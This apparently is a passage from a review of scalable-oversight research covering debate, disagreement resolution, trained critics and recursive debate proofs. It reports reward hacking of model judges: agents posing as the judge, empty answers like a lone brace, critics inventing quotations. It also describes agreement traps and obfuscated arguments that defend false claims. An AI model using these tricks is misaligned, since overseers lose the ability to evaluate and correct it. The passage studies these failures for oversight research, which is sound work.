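Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so much of the research uses weaker language models instead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used only model judges, as did Engels and colleagues when they estimated how far a chain of overseers reaches. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people and to eight models, and the models' results were mixed.

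GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other proprietary models showed no significant change. Whether debate appears to help or harm therefore depends on which model is tested.

Most of these models could already answer many of the questions, so a debate could add little. To get judges who started out wrong, Carro and colleagues told models to adopt a true or a false belief about the topic. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas people who actually held a false belief went from 20.0% to 44.4%. Neither change is significant by itself. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, went from 3.5% to 20.2%, so even the direction of the change depends on the model. A model may also treat the belief as an order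 to follow. The models were told to argue from the belief but to give it up for strong enough reasons, and they may differ in how they balance those two demands.

Panels of model judges did not significantly improve on the judges' pre-debate answers. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting but fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the copies had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those who were right did so more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7%). Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion helped in one setting, panels of seven judges drawn from different models. The debate lowered their accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, and discussion then raised it to 64.3%, a small overall gain.

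No simple correction turns a model judge's result into a prediction about human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges beat model judges under every scheme. Rahman and colleagues found that people scored 70.1%, about the same as GPT-4o with no special instructions (69.8%), while models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5%. Human and model judges perform differently partly because their prior knowledge differs. Developers also train models mainly to answer questions directly, so models may have had little training in weighing two opposed cases.

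Which results are relevant depends on who will judge in practice. If the officer will decide, she can learn little from experiments with model judges until someone repeats them with people. If a model will supply the reward in training, the results with model judges are the relevant ones, and the encouraging human results don't carry over. Even the results with model judges apply only to the particular model tested.

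### Experts who may change sides

Disagreement resolution borrows from human mediation, in which a third party helps people work out what they really disagree about. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, mostly by researchers at the University of Chicago, turns this into a procedure for two different models:

1. Each model answers the question separately and gives its reasoning. The procedure continues only if the answers differ.
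2. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, and notes whose argument is stronger on each. The aim is to find the crux, the premise, step or subquestion that the disagreement turns on.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, then restates its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five turns.
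5. The judge, who has taken no part so far, confirms the shared answer, overrules it or chooses between the two.

In the bus-pass case, the crux would be whether dropping people who moved away distorts the comparison. Both agents can check how many people each group lost. If the first agent finds the losses were uneven, it can withdraw its support for the conclusion, which a debater may not do.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to identify the intermediate result the solution needs. The answer is 3/7, because $(3 + 3/7) \times 7 = 24$. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose 6 when it answered alone. GPT-4o, one of the two experts, also chose 6, relying on $3 \times 7 + 3 = 24$, which leaves out a 7. The other expert, Claude Sonnet 4, chose 3/7. Each expert persuaded the other on the first turn, so they swapped answers, and on the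 second turn they swapped back. On the third, Claude noticed the unused 7 and stayed with 3/7, GPT-4o switched to it, and the judge confirmed the answer. In a debate on the same puzzle, Claude pointed out the missing 7 in the fourth round, and the judge again chose correctly.

The main experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two experts had initially answered correctly. The Chicago team tested two weak judges and two pairs of experts: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. In the debates, each expert defended its first answer.

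| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two experts who don't interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and expert pair. But debate was easy to beat. Exactly one expert was right on each question, so choosing between them at random would score 50%, slightly more than the debates did. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge did better reading two separate arguments than relying on a discussion between the experts.

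The better expert alone is harder to beat. On all three question sets, Claude was the better expert in its pair, and Kimi was better than GLM. Anyone who knew this from earlier tests could have scored 64.6% by taking the better expert's answers, without using the weaker expert, the discussion or the judge. The discussion did better than that only with GLM and Kimi, by about three points.

The researchers also ran a version without this shortcut, dropping questions until each expert was right about half the time, so that always siding with the same one would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution scored about 59%, so its discussions carry some information about which expert is right. Debate scored about 42%, which is odd because the paper's theory assumes that a judge with no ability still picks the right side half the time. Either the debates misled these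 judges or the judges sometimes chose an answer that neither side had defended.

### Agreement traps

A discussion can end with both experts right, with both wrong, or without agreement. The Chicago team calls the case where both are wrong an agreement trap. Let $P_{\text{right}}$ be the probability that the experts agree on the right answer, $P_{\text{split}}$ the probability that they never agree, and $q$ the judge's chance of picking the right side when they don't. Leaving out two small error terms, the accuracy of the scheme is

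$$P_{\text{right}} + q\,P_{\text{split}}.$$

The judge's ability enters only through $q$. In the experiment, the experts failed to agree in 12 of 619 discussions, so $q$ hardly mattered. When they did agree, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was supposed to verify their answer, but it adopted that answer 605 times out of 607.

This explains why the benefit depends on how weak the judge is. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. A stronger judge can learn from a debate, but has little chance to do so when the experts have already settled the question. The strongest judge was only GPT-4, so disagreement resolution may lose its advantage at a fairly modest level of judge ability.

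Judging by the accuracy figures, about 35% of the discussions ended in an agreement trap, even though one expert had started with the right answer every time. On the hardest questions, from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, Claude was right 63.6% of the time before it talked to GPT-4o. The scheme was right only about 38% of the time afterward, so the discussions lost more right answers than they produced. The puzzle about 24 nearly ended in an agreement trap too. Claude adopted 6 on the first turn, and if GPT-4o had kept its own answer, both would have agreed on 6 and the discussion would have stopped.

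The paper reports how often each expert kept or changed a right or wrong answer. From those figures one can work out how well the experts knew when to give way:

| Expert | Gave up its answer when right | Gave up its answer when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always gave way, whether it was right or wrong. Claude gave way about half the time, at similar rates when it was right and when it was wrong. Kimi was clearly more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one, and GLM somewhat more likely, which fits the much better results from pairing them. Telling GPT-4o or Claude to seek agreement, or to resist it, changed the scheme's accuracy by less than a point.

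The experts' stated confidence may not help a judge spot a trap. The Chicago team measured how reliable that confidence was with a score $\beta$, the average of $(Z - p)^2$, where $Z$ is 1 if the expert ends a turn with the right answer and 0 if not, and $p$ is its confidence. Lower scores are better. Turns that ended on the right answer scored about 0.1 and turns that ended on the wrong one about 0.5. The researchers read this as a sign that experts are better calibrated when they move towards the truth. But they counted "high" confidence as 0.75, so an expert that always reports high confidence scores 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The measured scores are close to those values, which suggests that the experts were usually confident whether they were right or wrong.

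The paper also proves that disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate when the judge is sufficiently weak and the experts are well calibrated. The proof shows that both experts end on the right answer with probability at least $1 - 8\beta$, where $\beta$ is the value for the worse-calibrated expert. This bound is useful only when $\beta$ is very small. With the confidence levels in the experiment, even an expert that was always right and always highly confident would have $\beta = 0.0625$, and the guarantee would be 50%. The proof therefore does not explain the measured gain.

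All of this assumes honest experts. The Chicago team states that its experts are supposed to follow instructions and reason reliably, and that a dishonest model would harm debate and disagreement resolution to a similar degree. That is doubtful, because a dishonest agent in a debate faces an opponent that must keep arguing against it, so the officer sees that the answer is in dispute. In disagreement resolution, the dishonest agent only has to persuade the other agent. When GPT-4o held the right answer, it gave it up 86% of the time without anyone trying to deceive it. If the other agent keeps its wrong answer on such a turn, the officer sees two experts in agreement.

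Training could produce the same problem without any intent to deceive. The Chicago team did not train the models on the scheme. If developers rewarded the agents whenever the judge accepted a shared answer, and the judge accepted nearly all such answers, the agents would get the most reward by agreeing quickly.

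## One model answers and another criticises

A critic responds to an answer that another agent has already given, and in some versions it may agree, whereas each expert in a debate has an answer to defend. The officer would get the bus-pass analysis as before, plus a note from a second model that might point out the missing movers or report no serious flaw.

Because the agent writes its own answer, this arrangement works for open-ended tasks as well as for choices between two options. In training, the agent can learn to give better answers, whereas a debater with an assigned side can only learn to argue better. Researchers often also call this arrangement "debate", even when the critic is free to agree.

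### Critics as help for people

Early critic models helped human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In a typical example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries written to mislead them.

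The same study compared how well a model can tell that an answer is flawed with how well it can explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers saw no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model may therefore have evidence that the bus-pass analysis is wrong and still give the officer nothing she can check.

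OpenAI later trained a critic for computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rank critiques of that code. Because the programmers knew where the bugs were, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good. The critic caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

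The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms. Reviewers who edited the critic's draft caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews would lead to better models after training, but did not test this.

### Critics for a weaker judge

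In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a weaker model replaces the human judge. The agent solves a programming problem or a grid-based logic puzzle. Another copy of the agent acts as the critic, deciding whether it agrees and giving its reasons. After two rounds of speeches, the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic.

The results are in macro-F1, a measure that penalises a judge for simply approving everything. For correct solutions, let $TP$ be the number the judge accepts, $FN$ the number it rejects, and $FP$ the number of wrong solutions it accepts. Then

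$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of two $F_1$ scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. If a judge accepts every solution from a model that is right 60.8% of the time, the judge's accuracy is also 60.8%. Its $F_1$ is 0.756 for correct solutions but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem themselves.

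| Agent and critic / judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
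| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

A critic helped by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7 points. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is valuable in training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the agent to repeat it.

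The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. All the models, including those in the two failed pairings, were better at checking solutions than at producing them. So even if evaluating is easier than producing, which is the assumption behind recursive reward modelling, a critic is no use to a judge that is already as good at evaluating.

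There are only five pairings, and the two conditions held together in three of them and failed together in two, so the results cannot show which condition matters, or whether both just reflect more capable models. The evidence that good judges check what the critic says is also less clear than the table suggests. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update by the same researchers, reports that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of relevant cases it identifies) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but the researchers still suspect that judges often just approve what the critic says.

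A commenter on the update raised a different objection, that macro-F1 might favour schemes with critics, because consultancy makes judges agree more often and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even when a judge is only guessing. The researchers responded by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. A guessing judge scores 50% on this measure however often it accepts solutions. The three successful pairings still gained 13 to 14 points, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

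The choice of baseline matters more in the three mathematics pairings that Elasky and colleagues added. They count two of these as successes, for a total of five out of eight. But for gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the agent defended the solution, and 0.746 when a critic also took part. The critic only offset the harm done by the agent's defence. For the larger Qwen pair, the corresponding scores were 0.641, 0.535 and 0.690, so the critic did improve on the judge alone.

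Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference in the three original successes. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole exchange. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a single decision like the officer's. But nobody had trained these critics to win, so they had not learned to mislead the judge.

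### How training finds a judge's weak spots

A model in training can only learn a trick that it happens to try. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of empty answer that some model judges accept as correct, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. For each, they multiplied $\hat p$, the rate at which the model produced it before training, by $a$, the rate at which the judge wrongly accepted it. They call the product exposure. With 256 answers per training step, the model can expect

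$$256 \times \hat p \times a$$

rewards per step for that trick. If a trick appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the model gets about three such rewards per step. A trick that appears in 0.5% of answers gets about one, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The model should therefore learn the more common trick first, although the judge falls for the other one more often.

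The prediction held in all 12 of the main runs in which a model exploited its judge. Using the acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right trick in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a single brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

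Models exploited their judges only on hard problems. The training method samples eight answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight, each accepted answer receives a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer in eight and 0.5 when it accepts six. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only accepted answer in its group, in which case training reinforces it strongly. This is a problem if the pattern holds more widely, because the tasks that most need oversight are hard.

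Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune a small model on the tricks, because the original model had produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Their experiment therefore shows which available trick a model learns first, but not how often a large model will come up with one unaided.

### Training an agent against a critic

A critic can warn the judge about a trick before the judge rewards it. Kenton and colleagues tested whether this reduces reward hacking over a whole training run. In their scheme, an agent solves a mathematics problem, a critic responds to the solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The agent earns $r$, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns $1-r$. Six favourable votes give them 0.75 and 0.25. The game is constant-sum, meaning that the two rewards always add up to the same amount.

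A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both answered and criticised, and it learned from both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

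On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the agent alone and 74.7% with the critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

The two-point gain is small. The researchers report a 99.9% probability that the critic's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent. The result is also less certain because the group with critics pools four runs with slightly different settings, while training on true answers has only one run.

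After its peak, accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off with one. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because nobody would know to stop there without an answer key.

The judge's verdicts also stayed informative for much longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the verdicts with the true answers. Let $t$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $w$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, $p$ the share of all answers that are right and $v$ the share of all answers that it accepts. The coefficient is

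$$(t - w)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{v(1-v)}}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The score falls if the judge accepts too many wrong answers or rejects too many right ones. This suits the scheme because the agent benefits from the first error and the critic from the second.

Without a critic, the agent learned to write comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and later nearly all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Agents trained with a critic didn't do this, though they still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem faulty. The researchers don't know exactly which tricks the critic prevented or how.

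### Weaker judges and stronger critics

In a further test, Kenton's team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the agent exploited this judge sooner. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the agent reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique. The reply had not helped with the normal judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that later speeches add little when the judge is capable.

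The verdicts improved without the speakers behaving any better. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the agent of misreading the problem, and the agent replied in capitals with accusations of its own. The researchers accept some of this behaviour, and in a blog post on the experiment they compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. After training, users would get only the agent's first answer, so a dishonest critic would do no harm as long as the agent learns to be right.

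Critics can become too strong, however. In preliminary runs without length limits, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won on nearly every problem, and the agent's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the agent must prepare for any attack. The team restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits worked, though critics were more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated.

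A hundred-word limit leaves enough room to say that an analysis dropped the people who moved away, but perhaps not enough to explain a subtle statistical error to someone who isn't a statistician. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Carro and colleagues describe preventing this as an open problem.

Several substitutes for a trained critic failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the agent learned to exploit the judge faster. Making the agent present its work in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Using critics that did not learn alongside the agent worked no better than using no critic.

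### Why other experiments came out differently

Kenton's team discusses a concurrent experiment by Wells and three co-authors, in which a critic exploited the judge even as the agent became more accurate. Wells's team also trained one model to both solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version, it sometimes agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last speech, when the agent could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

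The agent could improve while its judge got worse because training compares several answers to the same question, so it needs only a difference in how often right and wrong answers win. If a harsh critic gets the judge to accept just 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the judge makes many mistakes, but right answers still receive four times as much reward on average. If the critic wins against every answer, this difference disappears and the agent has nothing to learn from. This may have happened in the preliminary runs in which accuracy collapsed.

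Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the starting point. The model Wells used could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, so the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave room for improvement. The Google DeepMind model had harder problems and still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions.

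Other differences may matter as much. Wells and his co-authors used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, as one of their judges, and they set no strict word limit for their critics. Critics at Google DeepMind also took over when they had no limit, so the two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Neither team repeated the other's setup, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

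The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to compare such schemes, and in 2026 tried selecting answers instead of training a model. For each question it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. One can imitate a model that has learned to please the judge by drawing $n$ solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. If a solution has rank $k$ out of $N$, with $N$ the best, the chance of selecting it is

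$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected instead of 2%. The experimenters can use the same method to select the most damaging critiques, so they can strengthen the agent and the critic separately.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the strongest critiques gave no significant further gain. The critic's benefit seems to contradict the finding by Kenton's team that fixed critics didn't help. A likely reason for the difference is that selection can only pick among solutions a model already produces, so it can't teach the model a habit, such as posing as the judge, that works across questions and that a fixed critic never learns to counter.

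The result is also uncertain because the main analysis covered only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as the critiques became stronger. The analysis could therefore have missed a modest benefit. The critics had no private reasoning, and they often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. Letting the agent reply raised accuracy on programming and logic but lowered it on formal proofs.

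### Rewarding critics for being right

All these training schemes reward the critic for winning. Kenton's team also trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict learned slowly. Like the models of Saunders and colleagues, this second critic was better at detecting errors than at using them in an argument.

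Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a training method around critics that earn their reward by being right. The researchers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wanted a model that writes sound proofs, because a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal ones. A critic then learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. If the true score is $s$ and the critic predicts $s'$, it earns

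$$1 - |s' - s|.$$

Under this reward, a critic that gives a bad proof the correct score of 0 earns full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained another model, again from mathematicians' scores, to check whether the flaws listed in a critique are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the critic's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting scores. But the model that produced these ratings was also used in the reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

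Earlier work on recursive self-critique also stacked critiques on critiques, but without training anyone to write them. Shao and colleagues used the trained critic to reward a model for writing proofs and for assessing its own work. Leaving out a check on format, the reward is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the critic's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's own score and $m$ the rating of its self-assessment. A writer that produces a fatally flawed proof and admits it, with an accurate account of the flaw, earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. Producing a sound proof and recognising it as sound earns 1, so the writer does best to find and repair its mistakes before submitting.

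As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for mathematicians to find. Shao and colleagues had the critic examine each proof many times and had the second model check every reported flaw. If the second model confirmed enough critiques, the proof received the lowest score among them. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the data. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with expert judgement.

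With extra computing time to revise its work, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on a university competition. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the critic's assessment.

The writer started each round as a copy of the critic, so the scheme did not test whether a weak judge can supervise a much stronger agent. The scheme also began with expert scores for proofs and critiques. Training a critic for studies like the bus-pass analysis would first require statisticians who agree on which conclusions follow from the data, but the experts who reviewed opposing AI analyses did not agree very well.

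## Recursive debate with proved guarantees

A proof can cover every question of a given kind, provided its assumptions hold, while experiments show only how certain models behaved on certain questions. The main proofs about debate concern a recursive form with stricter rules than the debates described earlier. One agent splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one of them to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. The verdict on that claim settles the whole debate. On the grid, this combines recursive decomposition with assigned opponents, and the judge is a fixed procedure that consults a person at the end.

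By convention, Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. In the bus-pass case, Alice would split her conclusion into claims about the data cleaning, the comparison group and the arithmetic. Bob would dispute the claim about the comparison group. Alice would then split that claim into smaller ones, including that the analysis lost similar shares of people from both groups. Bob would dispute that one, and the officer would compare two percentages, 2% and 9%, and rule against Alice without needing to check the rest of the analysis.

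### How one small claim can settle a large question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents by having them debate copies of themselves. An answer may rest on a tree of arguments, objections and replies that is far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path down this tree. If both agents are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because one agent attacked the weakest point it could find at every turn and the other gave its best defence. The paper compares this to Go, where a novice can't evaluate a champion's move but can count the score at the end of a game between two champions.

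They illustrate the idea by counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are below 50. If she gives the correct number, 15, her total implies that there are 11 between 50 and 99, but there are only 10. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven halvings, she is defending a false claim about a single number, for example that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check Alice's sums and see that 91 is 7 × 13. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the same procedure takes 333 halvings.

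Checking such a count is a problem in PSPACE. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given enough time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can answer every question in PSPACE if both agents play perfectly, even though the judge has limited time. In the same time, a judge who answers alone can handle only the questions in the class P, and a judge who checks a single agent's answer can handle those in NP.

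The proof uses the alternating formula that Leike and colleagues later applied to recursive reward modelling,

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots),$$

where $q$ is the question, the $x_i$ are the agents' statements and $H$ is the judge's verdict. A fixed number of statements reaches only a fixed level of difficulty. Letting the number grow with the length of the question reaches all of PSPACE.

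This proof assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power. Bob may have to count the primes himself to know which half of a range contains the false count. Irving and colleagues therefore presented the result as an analogy and did not expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The only experiment with AI agents in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the agents chose the pixels, the judge sided with the honest agent 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't. Recursive debate imposes similar commitments on Alice, who has to answer every subclaim before she knows which one Bob will dispute.

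### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested recursive debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had each got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the problems were hard for them. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or waited to see which part of their argument was attacked before deciding what an ambiguous phrase meant. Changes to the rules dealt with these tricks. But the dishonest side could also build a long argument containing an error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they had no remedy for it.

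For example, a quick test can show that a 617-digit number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to know which range to dispute. If he presents the test as his own argument, Alice can reply that one of its steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which.

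Barnes and Christiano doubt that this case would fool a judge, since the two arguments look so different. They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim $F$. Alice picks a claim $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". Since $F$ is false, "$A$ implies $F$" is false exactly when $A$ is true, so only one of the two claims is false. She then splits each of them in a similar way, giving four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a random check has one chance in 1,024 of finding the false one. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could build obfuscated arguments for every physics problem in the study.

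The judge can't distrust every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments are often like this too. Two honest arguments in the study had about 30 claims each, even with less than half of the steps written out. The honest side could win on some of the smallest claims only if the judge was at least 99% sure.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the agents have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the agents to check in full, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. These two cases cover far less than PSPACE. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still names obfuscated arguments as the primary reason a debate might give a different result from expanding the whole argument.

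### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) dealt with obfuscation by giving up recursion. Alice writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads it all and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a false step because he can check each one himself. The scheme is "doubly efficient" because, for an argument of $T$ steps, the honest agent's work grows only slightly faster than $T$ and the number of human judgements doesn't grow at all. The honest agent wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

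This proof and the later ones model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. The agents predict the oracle's answers, and only the judge's questions go to real people.

Real people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also let the oracle answer at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

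The proof requires that small errors in such predictions do not add up to a different conclusion. If every probability in the oracle changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must change by at most $K\delta$. An average over many answers meets this requirement easily because it barely moves when a few answers change, but a test of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, since one answer can flip the result. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$. With a suitable $K$, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate makes the majority result more reliable. The researchers checked this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

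The scheme requires a lot of writing, since Alice has to write out everything. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about this work, describes a model that has learned a quick shortcut from its training data. A version of its reasoning that people could judge might be as long as those data. If the agents expand only the disputed steps, the argument becomes shorter, but the problem of obfuscation returns.

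The post also explores a way for Bob to expose an empty claim. If Alice claims to know that certain ranges contain no factors, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. If the copy also claims there are no factors, Bob produces them and wins. This doesn't work in general, because for some problems nobody can efficiently generate a solved example that looks like a real problem.

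### Estimating the flaws instead of finding them

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought recursion back with a different job for Bob. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The scheme works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. His estimates may depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
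3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

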